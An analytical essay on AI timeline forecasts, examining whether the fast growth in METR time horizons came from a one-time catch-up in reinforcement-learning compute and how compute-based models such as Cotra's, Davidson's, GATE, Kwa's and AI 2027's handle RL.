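Ryan Greenblatt revised his forecast soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), written for Redwood Research. At the start of that year he had thought scaling up RL might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He put the horizon's doubling time at 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He noted that the data would also fit a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

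Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. He thought progress could be slower, because RL on a fixed pretrained model might have diminishing returns and RL hadn't been scaled for long enough to rule that out. GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better base model than its predecessors, which suggested to him that OpenAI saw little to gain from more pretraining. In August 2025 he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research before 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and his probability that it would do so before 2033 from 50% to 45%.

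Daniel Kokotajlo, of the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, made a more direct case for the catch-up reading on 30 December 2025, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He asked whether the steeper METR trend was an early sign of superexponential growth. Theory gives some reason to expect such growth in time horizons, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon, so the curve must eventually shoot upwards. Kokotajlo leaned against that explanation because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, to which the theory doesn't apply. He also saw a simpler cause. Companies had begun to scale RL in 2024 and would struggle to keep up the pace as RL became most of their training compute. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average "starting about now", or whenever RL reached that point.

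He wasn't very confident in this view. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not, and that superexponential growth was plausible but unlikely. In his model, switching from the long-run doubling time to the recent one moved the forecast arrival of an automated coder by several years.

*METR Time Horizons* reached a similar conclusion a few weeks later. Its best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, because RL probably couldn't keep growing so fast for much more than another year. One of the paths it plotted returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. Readers of the post found some supporting evidence in the chart of 80% horizons, where progress stagnated after GPT-4, rose steeply while developers scaled RL, and then returned to roughly its old slope after o3. Claude Opus 4.6 fit that slower trend, even though its 50% horizon had attracted attention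 in February 2026. The 50% and 80% horizons had previously moved together, so one explanation was that noise had inflated the latest 50% values.

The predictions have been inaccurate for 2026. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes on the new tasks. Doubling every seven months from there would have brought the horizon to just under 9 hours by May 2026, and doubling every 170 days, as Greenblatt predicted, would have brought it to about 11 hours. METR's estimate was at least 16 hours. Kokotajlo's "about now" was too early unless RL was still some way from parity in December 2025, which his wording allows for. The chart in *METR Time Horizons* that shows a full return to the old rate by the end of 2026 also looks wrong.

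The longer forecast windows have not yet ended. Kokotajlo's window of a year or two and the period named in *METR Time Horizons* both run until December 2027. But anyone who postpones the expected slowdown each year should lose some confidence in it, and at least one large developer seems to have sped up instead. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as in the period up to October 2025. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

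### What could have filled the gap

Steady progress doesn't refute the idea that the fast gains were a one-time catch-up, because RL isn't the only thing that has changed. A benchmark score reflects everything a developer does, so it won't show a fall in RL's contribution if the contribution from other improvements rises by as much.

How much other sources of progress must increase to compensate depends on whether pretraining compute was already growing before parity. If it was growing with total compute, progress from training halves at Ord's exchange rate, and making up the difference would take an extra sixfold improvement in software efficiency every year. If it was flat before parity and grew afterwards, progress falls by only a fifth, and an extra 1.6-fold improvement a year would make up the difference. Even without that improvement, Epoch AI's index would slow only from 14 points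 a year to about 11, and the slowdown could take more than a year of data to detect.

OpenAI's figures suggest that something like this second case happened there. In late 2026 the company published the perplexity of its pretrained models, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text (lower is better). As Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. Large improvements followed, starting with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and continuing to GPT-6.2. So apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining began to contribute again at about the time the gains from scaling RL should have started to shrink.

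This chart is the best public evidence that the catch-up reading can still hold in 2026, but it comes from one company. Toby Ord suspects that its shape is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little unseen text to test on. The models also don't all divide text into tokens the same way, which affects the scores. Better data and algorithms improve perplexity too, so the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more compute.

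AI itself may have filled some of the gap. METR attributes roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with wide uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae also reports that METR thinks progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a recovery. Similarly, seven months may be too long a doubling time to expect time horizons to return to, since the estimate includes the long stretch after GPT-4 when they hardly grew.

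Whether the fast trend lasts then depends on what is now sustaining it. The return of pretraining could be another catch-up. If pretraining takes only 7% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, as SemiAnalysis estimates, it could grow by up to 1.2 OOMs more than total compute before, like RL, it can grow only as fast as the total. Any increase in its share would have to come from RL or other uses. Better algorithms and AI assistance have no such limit. Their returns may diminish, but they don't have to slow down when RL reaches parity.

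A series of temporary boosts could also look like a lasting trend. *METR Time Horizons* bases this point on RL, which raised capability a great deal while using a small part of total compute. If developers find another method that starts equally small, they can scale it just as quickly. Kokotajlo considered modelling this as a yearly chance that a new approach changes the slope of the trend. Nobody has a good estimate of that chance, and one success since 2024 provides little evidence for one.

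AI Futures Project mentions a cruder guide, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. The fast trend was about two and a half years old in November 2026, so the rule would extend it to the middle of 2029, by which time the 50% horizon would have passed a working year. That seems too long, because one of the main causes of the trend has a known limit. Growth in the 80% horizons seemed to slow after o3, but neither the 50% horizons nor Epoch AI's index shows a clear slowdown. It is therefore reasonable to expect the 50% horizon on checkable tasks to keep doubling every four or five months for another year, though with less confidence than if all the measures agreed. After that, the seven-month doubling time should get much more weight.

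## Do compute-based forecasting models count RL compute like pretraining compute?

Most compute-based forecasting models count RL compute like pretraining compute. The best-known ones have a single quantity for training compute, so a FLOP counts the same in either stage. While RL used little compute, even a tenfold increase in it barely changed the total, so forecasters who used these models had to attribute most of the resulting gains to better software. Projecting that software progress forward assumes that developers will soon find something else that takes as little compute to scale as RL did. This can make a forecast a year or more too early, although the error shrinks as RL compute approaches pretraining compute, and forecasts may then be too late.

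### One equation and four models

The models share an equation:

E = C × S

Here C is training compute, S is software efficiency and E is effective compute. A forecaster estimates the threshold of E at which AI could automate some body of work, then works out when E will reach it. The growth rates of C and S, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year, add up to the growth rate of E. If C grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and S by 0.5, E grows by 1.1 OOMs a year and closes a gap of 6 OOMs in about five and a half years.

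An influential early version was *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), by Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated how much compute developers would need to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms. TAI is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's estimates came from comparisons with biology. The lowest, about 10²⁸ FLOP, was based on the computation a human brain performs by age 32, and the highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, on all the computation in nervous systems over the course of evolution. C was the largest training run a developer could afford in a given year, and S doubled every two to three years up to a limit. According to Epoch AI's summary, the model gave TAI a probability of about 8% before 2030 and 47% before 2050. Its median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

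RL enters Cotra's model through the amount of compute that TAI requires. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. K × P^α is how many such horizons the model needs. A model that predicts tokens gets feedback almost at once, but one that learns by RL may have to finish a long task first. Cotra's example is a model with 3 billion parameters that learns to pick up new video games as quickly as a person. If each horizon is an hour of play, H is 3,600 seconds and training takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 3,600 times as much as with a one-second horizon.

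The formula doesn't account for adding a small amount of RL to a model that has already learned most of its skills from pretraining, which takes less compute per example. Developers later did this. Cotra did consider ways to shorten the horizon, including training models on short steps of verbal reasoning and having them chain the steps together, which is similar to how reasoning models work.

In Tom Davidson's full takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, C is still the largest training run, but S now grows with research effort, and research speeds up as AI automates more of it. Davidson counts every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute per FLOP. He leaves out data and training environments, and RL has no term of its own. His best guess is that going from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them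 (his definition of AGI) takes 4 OOMs of effective compute, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. At 0.5 OOMs a year, his rough estimate without automation, 4 OOMs would take eight years. When the model includes automation and uncertainty about the inputs, the median is about three years. Its median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than biological anchors gave with the same training requirements.

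Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links a similar model of AI development to a model of the whole economy. It starts from the world's stock of usable AI compute, measured in FLOP a year, and divides it between training and inference. Software efficiency grows as follows, until it nears a ceiling:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

In *GATE*, I is spending on software research, θ sets how productive that spending is, and λ sets how much more progress extra spending buys. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. Once effective compute comes within a set distance of the threshold for full automation, the share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If that distance is 4 OOMs, each OOM automates a quarter of the tasks that people still did at the start. RL appears only in a footnote, as one of several training phases that developers run more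 or less continuously. Inference has its own term, which converts longer thinking into an equivalent amount of training. *GATE* is a tool for exploring scenarios, so its dates depend on the settings its users choose.

Thomas Kwa's model of February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, simplifies the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. It has two equations:

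dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln E − ln E₅₀))

The first equation gives the growth of software efficiency. L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, so people concentrate on the remaining 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder. The second equation calculates f from effective compute using σ, an S-shaped curve that reaches one half at E₅₀ and rises faster when v is larger. C grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. Together they multiply effective compute by 13 a year, or 1.1 OOMs, and software supplies more than 60% of those OOMs. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032. This model also has no separate term for RL.

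### How RL's gains end up in S

Suppose a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on pretraining and raises RL compute from 1 unit to 1,000. RL compute grows by 3 OOMs, but total training compute only doubles, from 1,001 units to 2,000. At Ord's exchange rate, which makes an OOM of RL worth a third of an OOM of pretraining, the model improves as much as it would with ten times the pretraining compute. A forecaster who sees C double and E rise tenfold will conclude that S rose fivefold. If an OOM of RL is instead worth two thirds of an OOM of pretraining, E rises a hundredfold and S appears to rise fiftyfold.

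That conclusion is correct about the past, because each FLOP did yield more, but it misleads forecasters who treat it as a continuing rate. The table assumes that the rise in RL took one year, that pretraining compute was constant during that year, and that other software improvements contribute a factor of three every year. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, both grow fourfold a year. RL keeps Ord's exchange rate throughout.

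| | Year of the catch-up | Forecast for the next year | What happens in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (C) | 2 times | 4 times | 4 times |
| Software efficiency (S) | 15 times | 15 times | 5 times |
| Effective compute (E) | 30 times | 60 times | 19 times |

Effective compute grows by 6 OOMs in 3.4 years at the forecast rate but takes 4.7 years at the true rate, so the forecast is 16 months early. Over 12 OOMs, the error would be more than two and a half years.

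Few forecasters would extrapolate from a single year. If they average over four years that include one catch-up, the fivefold gain adds a factor of 1.5 a year, and software that really improves threefold a year seems to improve 4.5-fold. Kwa's figure of 5 is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of 3 for 2020 to 2025, and RL may be part of the reason. But Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses from other models and asking around, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from RL.

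### How much of o1's gain was compute

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match OpenAI's first reasoning models. It fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for earlier GPT models, then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning setting) matched the score predicted for a model with about nine times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Across several models and tests, the central estimate was about ten times, with a range from one to 100.

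Reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute, so C rose by a factor of at most 1.2. S therefore has to account for a factor of at least 7.5, or more than 90% of the gain in OOMs. This single change equals almost two years of software progress at the threefold annual rate.

Some of this gain comes from longer thinking rather than training. When Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with and without extended thinking, it found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. If the same was true of o1, training accounts for about half of its gain.

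| Source of the gain | Factor | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | 1.2 | C |
| The rest of the gain from reasoning training | 2.5 | S |
| Longer thinking | 3 | S, unless the model treats inference separately |
| Total | 9 | |

The last factor fits *GATE*'s inference term fairly well. That term multiplies effective training compute by ι^(1/m), where ι is the increase in inference compute and m is between 1 and 2. Extended thinking made Claude write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which multiplies effective training compute by 3.2 to 4.5 when m is 2. Davidson's model also allows that using a great deal of compute to run AI could bring full automation sooner. Cotra's and Kwa's models have no such term, so a forecaster has to include this gain in S, even though it requires extra compute for every answer.

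These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from, and some of the test questions may have been in the training data. It also ignored other algorithmic progress when it fitted the curve, so it may have underestimated the gain. The division between C and S is more reliable because training compute rose only slightly. Even if the true gain was only threefold, C explains less than a fifth of it.

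Epoch AI called reasoning training a major algorithmic innovation, possibly larger than the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. On that view, the gain belongs in S, which has always averaged occasional large advances with many small ones. That is fair for the discovery of reasoning training, but not for the later gains from scaling RL from o1's level to parity with pretraining. Developers got those gains largely by adding compute, and repeating them would take more compute than it did the first time.

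### When adding up FLOP overstates RL

Once RL is large, treating all FLOP alike causes the opposite error. If a developer using equal compute for RL and pretraining increases RL compute tenfold, total compute rises 5.5-fold. At Ord's exchange rate, this is equivalent to only a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute. A forecaster who expects capability to follow total compute will therefore overestimate effective compute by a factor of 2.5. One who works backwards from capability will conclude that software efficiency has fallen by 60%, even though algorithms have not got worse.

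Suppose an OOM of RL is worth *r* OOMs of pretraining, and RL makes up a share *s* of training compute. Adding up FLOP then gives RL too little credit while *s* is below *r* and too much once *s* is above it, because a 1% increase in RL raises the total by *s*% but is worth *r*% more pretraining. If *r* is one third, the error changes direction when RL uses half as much compute as pretraining, and if *r* is one half, it does so when the two use equal amounts.

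If RL was near parity by 2026, the error may already be changing direction. Estimates of S from 2024 and 2025 would then be too high for forecasting future progress, while estimates from 2027 could be too low if developers keep shifting compute towards RL. A forecaster who sees measured software progress slow should check whether RL's share of compute has risen before concluding that research has become harder.

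### When one number is enough

The best argument for using total compute is that developers decide where it goes. If RL stops yielding gains, they can move compute back to pretraining or to something new, and the total should still track progress. To extend the example slightly, let P be pretraining compute and R be RL compute, and suppose effective compute is proportional to P × R^*r*. For a fixed total, the best split is R = *r* × P, where another FLOP helps equally in either stage. RL then gets a quarter of the compute if *r* is one third and two fifths if *r* is two thirds.

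A developer that keeps to the best split between pretraining and RL as its budget grows increases pretraining compute P and RL compute R at the same rate as total compute C. Effective compute then grows in proportion to C^(1+*r*), so total compute predicts progress well. The forecaster doesn't need to know how much RL compute anyone uses, provided the data come from a period when the split was stable.

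The years since 2024 were not such a period. Under the same formula with *r* at one third, a developer that moved from 0.1% RL to the best split would get a one-time gain of a factor of 4.7 without using any more compute. The formula also suggests that a developer that splits its compute equally between RL and pretraining is using too much of it for RL, unless an OOM of RL is worth a full OOM of pretraining. Developers may do this because returns to RL are better than Ord thinks, or because, once they have a pretrained model, they have good reason to keep adding RL until a new pretraining run is worth its cost.

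Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, written before reasoning models existed, argues that software progress may depend on hardware, because some algorithms work only at large scale and researchers need compute to test new ones. This would explain why software and hardware have contributed about equally in areas as different as chess engines and mathematical optimisation. RL fits the argument quite well, since it achieves little on a weak base model. But software may not keep improving at the rate of 2024 and 2025, because the same growth in compute could produce smaller software gains once RL has caught up.

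Reasoning training also improves some skills much more than others, which a single number can't represent. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Mathematics scores rose far above the earlier trend, while scores for creative writing and for guessing where a photo was taken hardly changed. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview was barely better than GPT-4o at editing text. A model can therefore have nine times the effective compute of its predecessor for science questions and about the same amount for editing. In *GATE*, a ninefold gain in effective compute automates almost a quarter of the tasks within a 4-OOM gap. If reasoning training helps with only half of those tasks, the true figure is closer to an eighth. *GATE* lists among its limitations that it reduces algorithmic progress to one dimension.

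Total compute would also become a worse guide if developers ran short of RL tasks. Epoch AI doubted that a general shortage of data would hold AI back, partly because data needs to grow by only about half as many orders of magnitude as compute. It was more worried about essential tasks for which good data are scarce. This problem is especially severe for RL on checkable tasks. Developers could respond by shifting compute back to pretraining, but this would help little with skills that models learn mainly from practice.

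### How much the dates depend on S

Compute-based forecasts have already underestimated software progress once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates of spending and chip prices were close. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 200%. Over ten years, that difference alone amounts to 3.6 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. In 2025, John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model and also lowered the compute assumed necessary for AGI, which moved the predicted date of AGI from 2043 to about 2030.

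Astral Codex Ten considers the acceleration of 2024 probably too small to matter to a model that spans about 12 OOMs. That is right if RL is a one-off gain, since a factor of nine is just under 1 OOM, or about a year of growth at current rates. But the acceleration would matter if a forecaster mistook that gain for a faster trend. Estimates of S from before 2024 can't contain this mistake. For example, Epoch AI's 2023 interactive model, whose median date for TAI was 2029, took its rate of software progress from computer vision. Forecasts with older inputs are more likely to miss RL's contribution entirely.

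In the newest of these models, faster diminishing returns to software research (a higher β) and slower automation for a given gain in effective compute (a lower *v*) delay 99% automation most, according to Kwa's sensitivity analysis for METR. The other parameters have modest effects. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. Kwa thinks the most important uncertainties for the date are how to measure algorithmic progress and how effective compute relates to the share of real tasks that AI can automate.

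Kwa gives most inputs a range but sets the current growth of S at exactly fivefold a year, so his analysis doesn't show what would happen if that figure includes a one-off gain from RL. A rough calculation gives an idea of the effect. With the middle values of his ranges, going from January 2026 to 99% automation takes 6.3 OOMs of effective compute. If C keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and S fivefold, that point comes in the autumn of 2031. If S grows only threefold a year, it comes in early 2033, about 17 months later. The calculation leaves out two parts of Kwa's model: the slower growth of compute after 2029, which would delay automation, and the help that AI gives to research, which would bring it forward.

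Even so, Kwa has a reason to expect fast progress to continue. Developers have already scaled pretraining, RL from human feedback, RL for agents and inference, and he thinks one or two more such dimensions could be enough. In the four-year example above, keeping S at 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold would require another gain as large as RL's about every four years. That is possible given the record so far, but a forecaster who relies on it should say so and give it a probability, because using a high value of S assumes these further gains without arguing for them.

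## What did AI 2027 assume about RL, and what changes without it?

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes a scenario in which RL keeps improving models even after it makes up most of their training. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Neither the scenario nor its supporting forecasts of compute, timelines and takeoff give a figure for returns to RL. RL affects the dates mostly through METR's time-horizon trend, so the effect of a slowdown depends on how the forecasters extended that trend. If progress slows two years in, the superhuman coder arrives about 7 months later on one of their curves and 27 months later on the other.

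A superhuman coder (SC) is a stricter milestone than an automated coder. An AI company reaches it when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic considered 2027 one of the most likely years for this, but their overall medians in April 2025 were 2030 and 2028, respectively (*Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic 2025).

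### What the texts say about RL

By January 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain is training its model Agent-2 almost continuously with RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Each day it updates the model on data that the previous day's version generated. It also spends about $4 billion a year paying people to record themselves solving long tasks. In a footnote, AI Futures Project adds that the company still sees "large returns to continued post-training" at this point. This is the closest the scenario comes to a claim about returns to RL, and it doesn't quantify them.

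In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain makes a breakthrough in iterated distillation and amplification. OpenBrain first spends extra inference compute to get better answers from a model, for example by letting it think longer or consult other AIs. It then uses RL to train the model to reach the same answers with less thinking, and repeats the process with the improved model. Early versions of the method worked mainly on tasks with checkable answers, but by 2027 the scenario's models can also judge more subjective work. A shortage of checkable tasks would therefore matter less to OpenBrain than to developers today, if the models' judgements are good enough to train on.

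The numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which estimates how a leading company divides its compute. Dean calls this estimate a best guess. The last row of the table multiplies his shares by his figures for the company's total compute.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs, share of all compute | 40% | 40% | 40% | 30%, falling to 20% |
| Post-training, share of training runs | 40% | 50% | 60% | 90%, rising to 95% |
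| Synthetic data, share of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27%, falling to 22% |
| Research experiments, share of all compute | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14%, rising to 35% |
| Post-training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁸ |

Dean therefore expected post-training to use as much compute as pretraining in 2025. In his figures, post-training compute grows about fivefold in 2025 and again in 2026, then less than threefold in 2027. That is far slower than the tenfold growth about every four months between o1 and o3. If RL compute growth slows once it matches pretraining, Dean's forecast still holds, but the slowdown would undermine the timeline forecasts, because they extend a trend from a period when RL compute was growing much faster.

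Dean probably put parity too early because he overestimated how much RL developers were already doing. He thought OpenAI had used an average of 100,000 H100 chips on RL for two and a half months in 2024. At the 20% utilisation he assumed for post-training, that is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 200 times Erdil's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. His split also gives training runs about three fifths of research and development compute through 2026, but Denain and Wu (2026) find in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs use less than half. Dean's category may include some unreleased models, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

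Once OpenBrain has its superhuman coder, growth in RL compute hardly matters to the story. Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and its two successors each add 1 × 10²⁸, so cumulative training compute only doubles while AI goes from roughly expert-level engineering to superintelligence. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume no increase in training compute at all. They do give a 30% chance that the skills a superhuman coder lacks as a researcher would take much more compute to train with RL, perhaps because teams of agents would have to practise on very long research projects. Human researchers without AI help would then need about five years to close the gap, compared with two if the training took no more compute.

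### How the two timeline methods work

Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method, time-horizon extension, starts from early 2025, when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They estimate the horizon a superhuman coder (SC) needs, count the doublings required to reach it, and add up the time those doublings take. Lifland's median estimate is ten working years (20,000 hours), which takes about 16 doublings. Jurkovic's is a month and a half, or about ten doublings. They then add a median of four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about one month because companies have better models internally than they have released, and adjust for help from AI.

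With exponential growth, every doubling takes 4.5 months. With superexponential growth, each takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third 3.6. The time needed for *n* doublings is:

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth a 45% chance each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both left 10% for subexponential growth, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes longer than the last. They suggest this could happen if each longer horizon requires a lot of training on tasks of that length. That is a real possibility for RL, because each attempt at a longer task takes more compute.

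RL helps bring the forecast date forward in two ways in this method. The starting doubling time of 4.5 months is a compromise between METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025 and faster recent trends, including 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic also cite this speed-up as evidence for superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, and they suggest "scaling up agency training" (RL on long tasks) as a possible cause. But if RL gave developers a one-time boost, which METR said was possible, the speed-up isn't evidence for a faster long-run trend or for superexponential growth.

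Lifland puts more weight on their second method, benchmarks-and-gaps. It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. The best AI score was about 0.6 in early 2025, and a curve fitted to past scores reaches 1.5 in 2026, which they think is about what the best human could achieve in eight hours. They then estimate how much more progress is needed to get from there to an SC. The table gives median estimates in months of progress at the 2024 rate. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

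| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters disagree most about work without outside feedback, where it is least clear how much RL on checkable tasks helps. Jurkovic thought such training might well generalise to other work. Lifland expected AI to be only slightly worse at work without feedback, but worried that it would keep improving on checkable tasks by trying many things and seeing what works, which helps little when there is no test. If gains from RL flatten because useful checkable tasks run out, the gap between the two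 kinds of work could grow even while benchmark scores keep rising.

*Comments on AI 2027* raises the objection that people are bad at guessing which capabilities a job needs, so new gaps tend to appear once AI has crossed the old ones. It also gives the reply that, with earlier benchmarks, it was usually clearer that a perfect score would fall far short of the real job. That is fair for RE-Bench, which resembles real research engineering, but 5.5 months still seems a small allowance for everything Lifland hadn't thought of.

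### Where an RL slowdown would enter

The simplest way to represent a slowdown in the horizon method is to lengthen the doubling time. The table gives the months from March 2025 until AI reaches each forecaster's threshold, before any adjustment for cost, internal models or help from AI. In the last row, progress slows in March 2027, and every remaining doubling takes 7/4.5 times as long as it otherwise would.

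| | Lifland, exponential | Lifland, superexponential | Jurkovic, exponential | Jurkovic, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 73 | 37 | 45 | 29 |
| Seven-month starting doubling time | 114 | 57 | 70 | 46 |
| Slowdown after two years | 101 | 44 | 56 | 32 |

The choice of growth curve affects the forecast date more than the slowdown does. Without a slowdown, the horizon reaches Lifland's threshold in April 2031 if it grows exponentially and in April 2028 if it grows superexponentially. On the superexponential curve, the horizon has reached 38 hours by March 2027 and the remaining nine doublings take 13 months, so there is little growth left for a later slowdown to delay.

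The scenario needs even faster growth than this. AI Futures Project wrote that by March 2027, AI might succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people several years, far beyond 38 hours. Getting there requires faster doublings than the median from the start, a lot of help from AI, or some of both.

The last row of the table also assumes that after progress slows, each doubling still takes 10% less time than the one before. If RL was the reason doubling times were shrinking, that assumption is wrong. If horizons follow the superexponential curve until March 2027 and then double every seven months, AI would reach Lifland's threshold 50 months late instead of seven. So a forecaster who expects RL to flatten has to decide whether superexponential growth has a cause other than RL, such as doubling a task's length adding less difficulty when the task is already long. That could be true, but the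 speed-up since 2024 is poor evidence for it.

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, AI would cross the gaps more slowly if RL scaling slowed. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute half of 2024's progress to more compute and half to better algorithms. If compute's contribution halved, overall progress would slow by a quarter, and Lifland's estimate of the time needed to cross the gaps would rise from 42.5 months to about 57.

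AI assistance cuts this delay from 14 months to about five. Lifland's median estimate is that an SC would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and the speed-up grows as AI crosses the gaps. With this speed-up, the 42.5 months of progress take about 26 months, or about 31 if compute contributes half as much.

That cushion was too large in the original forecast because of a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the *extra* speed from AI, so that a multiplier rising from 1.1 to 8.5 would be 1.87 at the halfway point, but their code gave 3.06. In December 2025 they reported that the bug had moved their median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early. AI Futures Project's model from that month put full automation of coding roughly three to five years later than the original, in large part because it assumed less help from AI beforehand.

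The benchmarks-and-gaps model includes a slowdown, but for other reasons. Lifland and Jurkovic halved the growth rate of compute from 2029, when they expected investment to become harder to increase, and halved human-driven progress from about 2028. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* considered even these reduced rates implausibly high. If RL compute slows at parity, part of the slowdown should start two or three years earlier than in their model.

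### A curve that nearly fixes its own date

In 2025 a computational physicist reviewed the code and published a long critique of both methods. The most important objection is that the superexponential curve reaches an infinite horizon in December 2028, whatever horizon it starts from and however long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

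Under superexponential growth, the starting horizon hardly affects when AI reaches Lifland's threshold either. If the horizon in March 2025 had been one minute instead of 15, AI would reach the threshold 18 months later under exponential growth, but less than three months later under superexponential growth. Even a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds would add only eight months under superexponential growth. By contrast, if each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, AI would reach the threshold 14 months later. Lifland and Jurkovic had offered little evidence for the 10% and had not included any uncertainty about it.

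The critic also doubted Lifland and Jurkovic's reasons for expecting this shape. On the curve, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 37% less time than going from one-day to two-day tasks. They thought something like this was true for people but were unsure about AI. The critic replied that AI learns from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, which would make the true trend more superexponential. The critic pointed out that shrinking delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland and Jurkovic later agreed that their argument was mistaken.

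Lifland had already changed the model in May 2025, after earlier feedback, to address part of this. He made superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons, which moved the horizon method's median by about five months, and treated the rate at which doubling times shrink as uncertain, which moved it by about one month. A larger change, to account better for diminishing returns to software research, added 13 months. Overall, the median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. Lifland argued that anyone who enters a much lower starting horizon should also lower the chance that growth is already superexponential, since the arguments for it are stronger at long horizons. He accepted some of the later critique too, but disagreed with the critic about method.

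His reply deals well with the nanosecond example, which nobody would take seriously as an input. But once superexponential growth has begun, the curve still reaches infinity within ten times the current doubling time if the 10% rate holds. A forecaster who uses this curve will therefore barely change their forecast if RL disappoints and the next models have horizons a few times shorter than expected. The forecast does respond in proportion to the doubling time, but nobody can measure a change in the doubling time until several more models come out. Evidence that RL is flattening should instead lower the probability of superexponential growth, which Lifland and Jurkovic set largely by judgement in April 2025.

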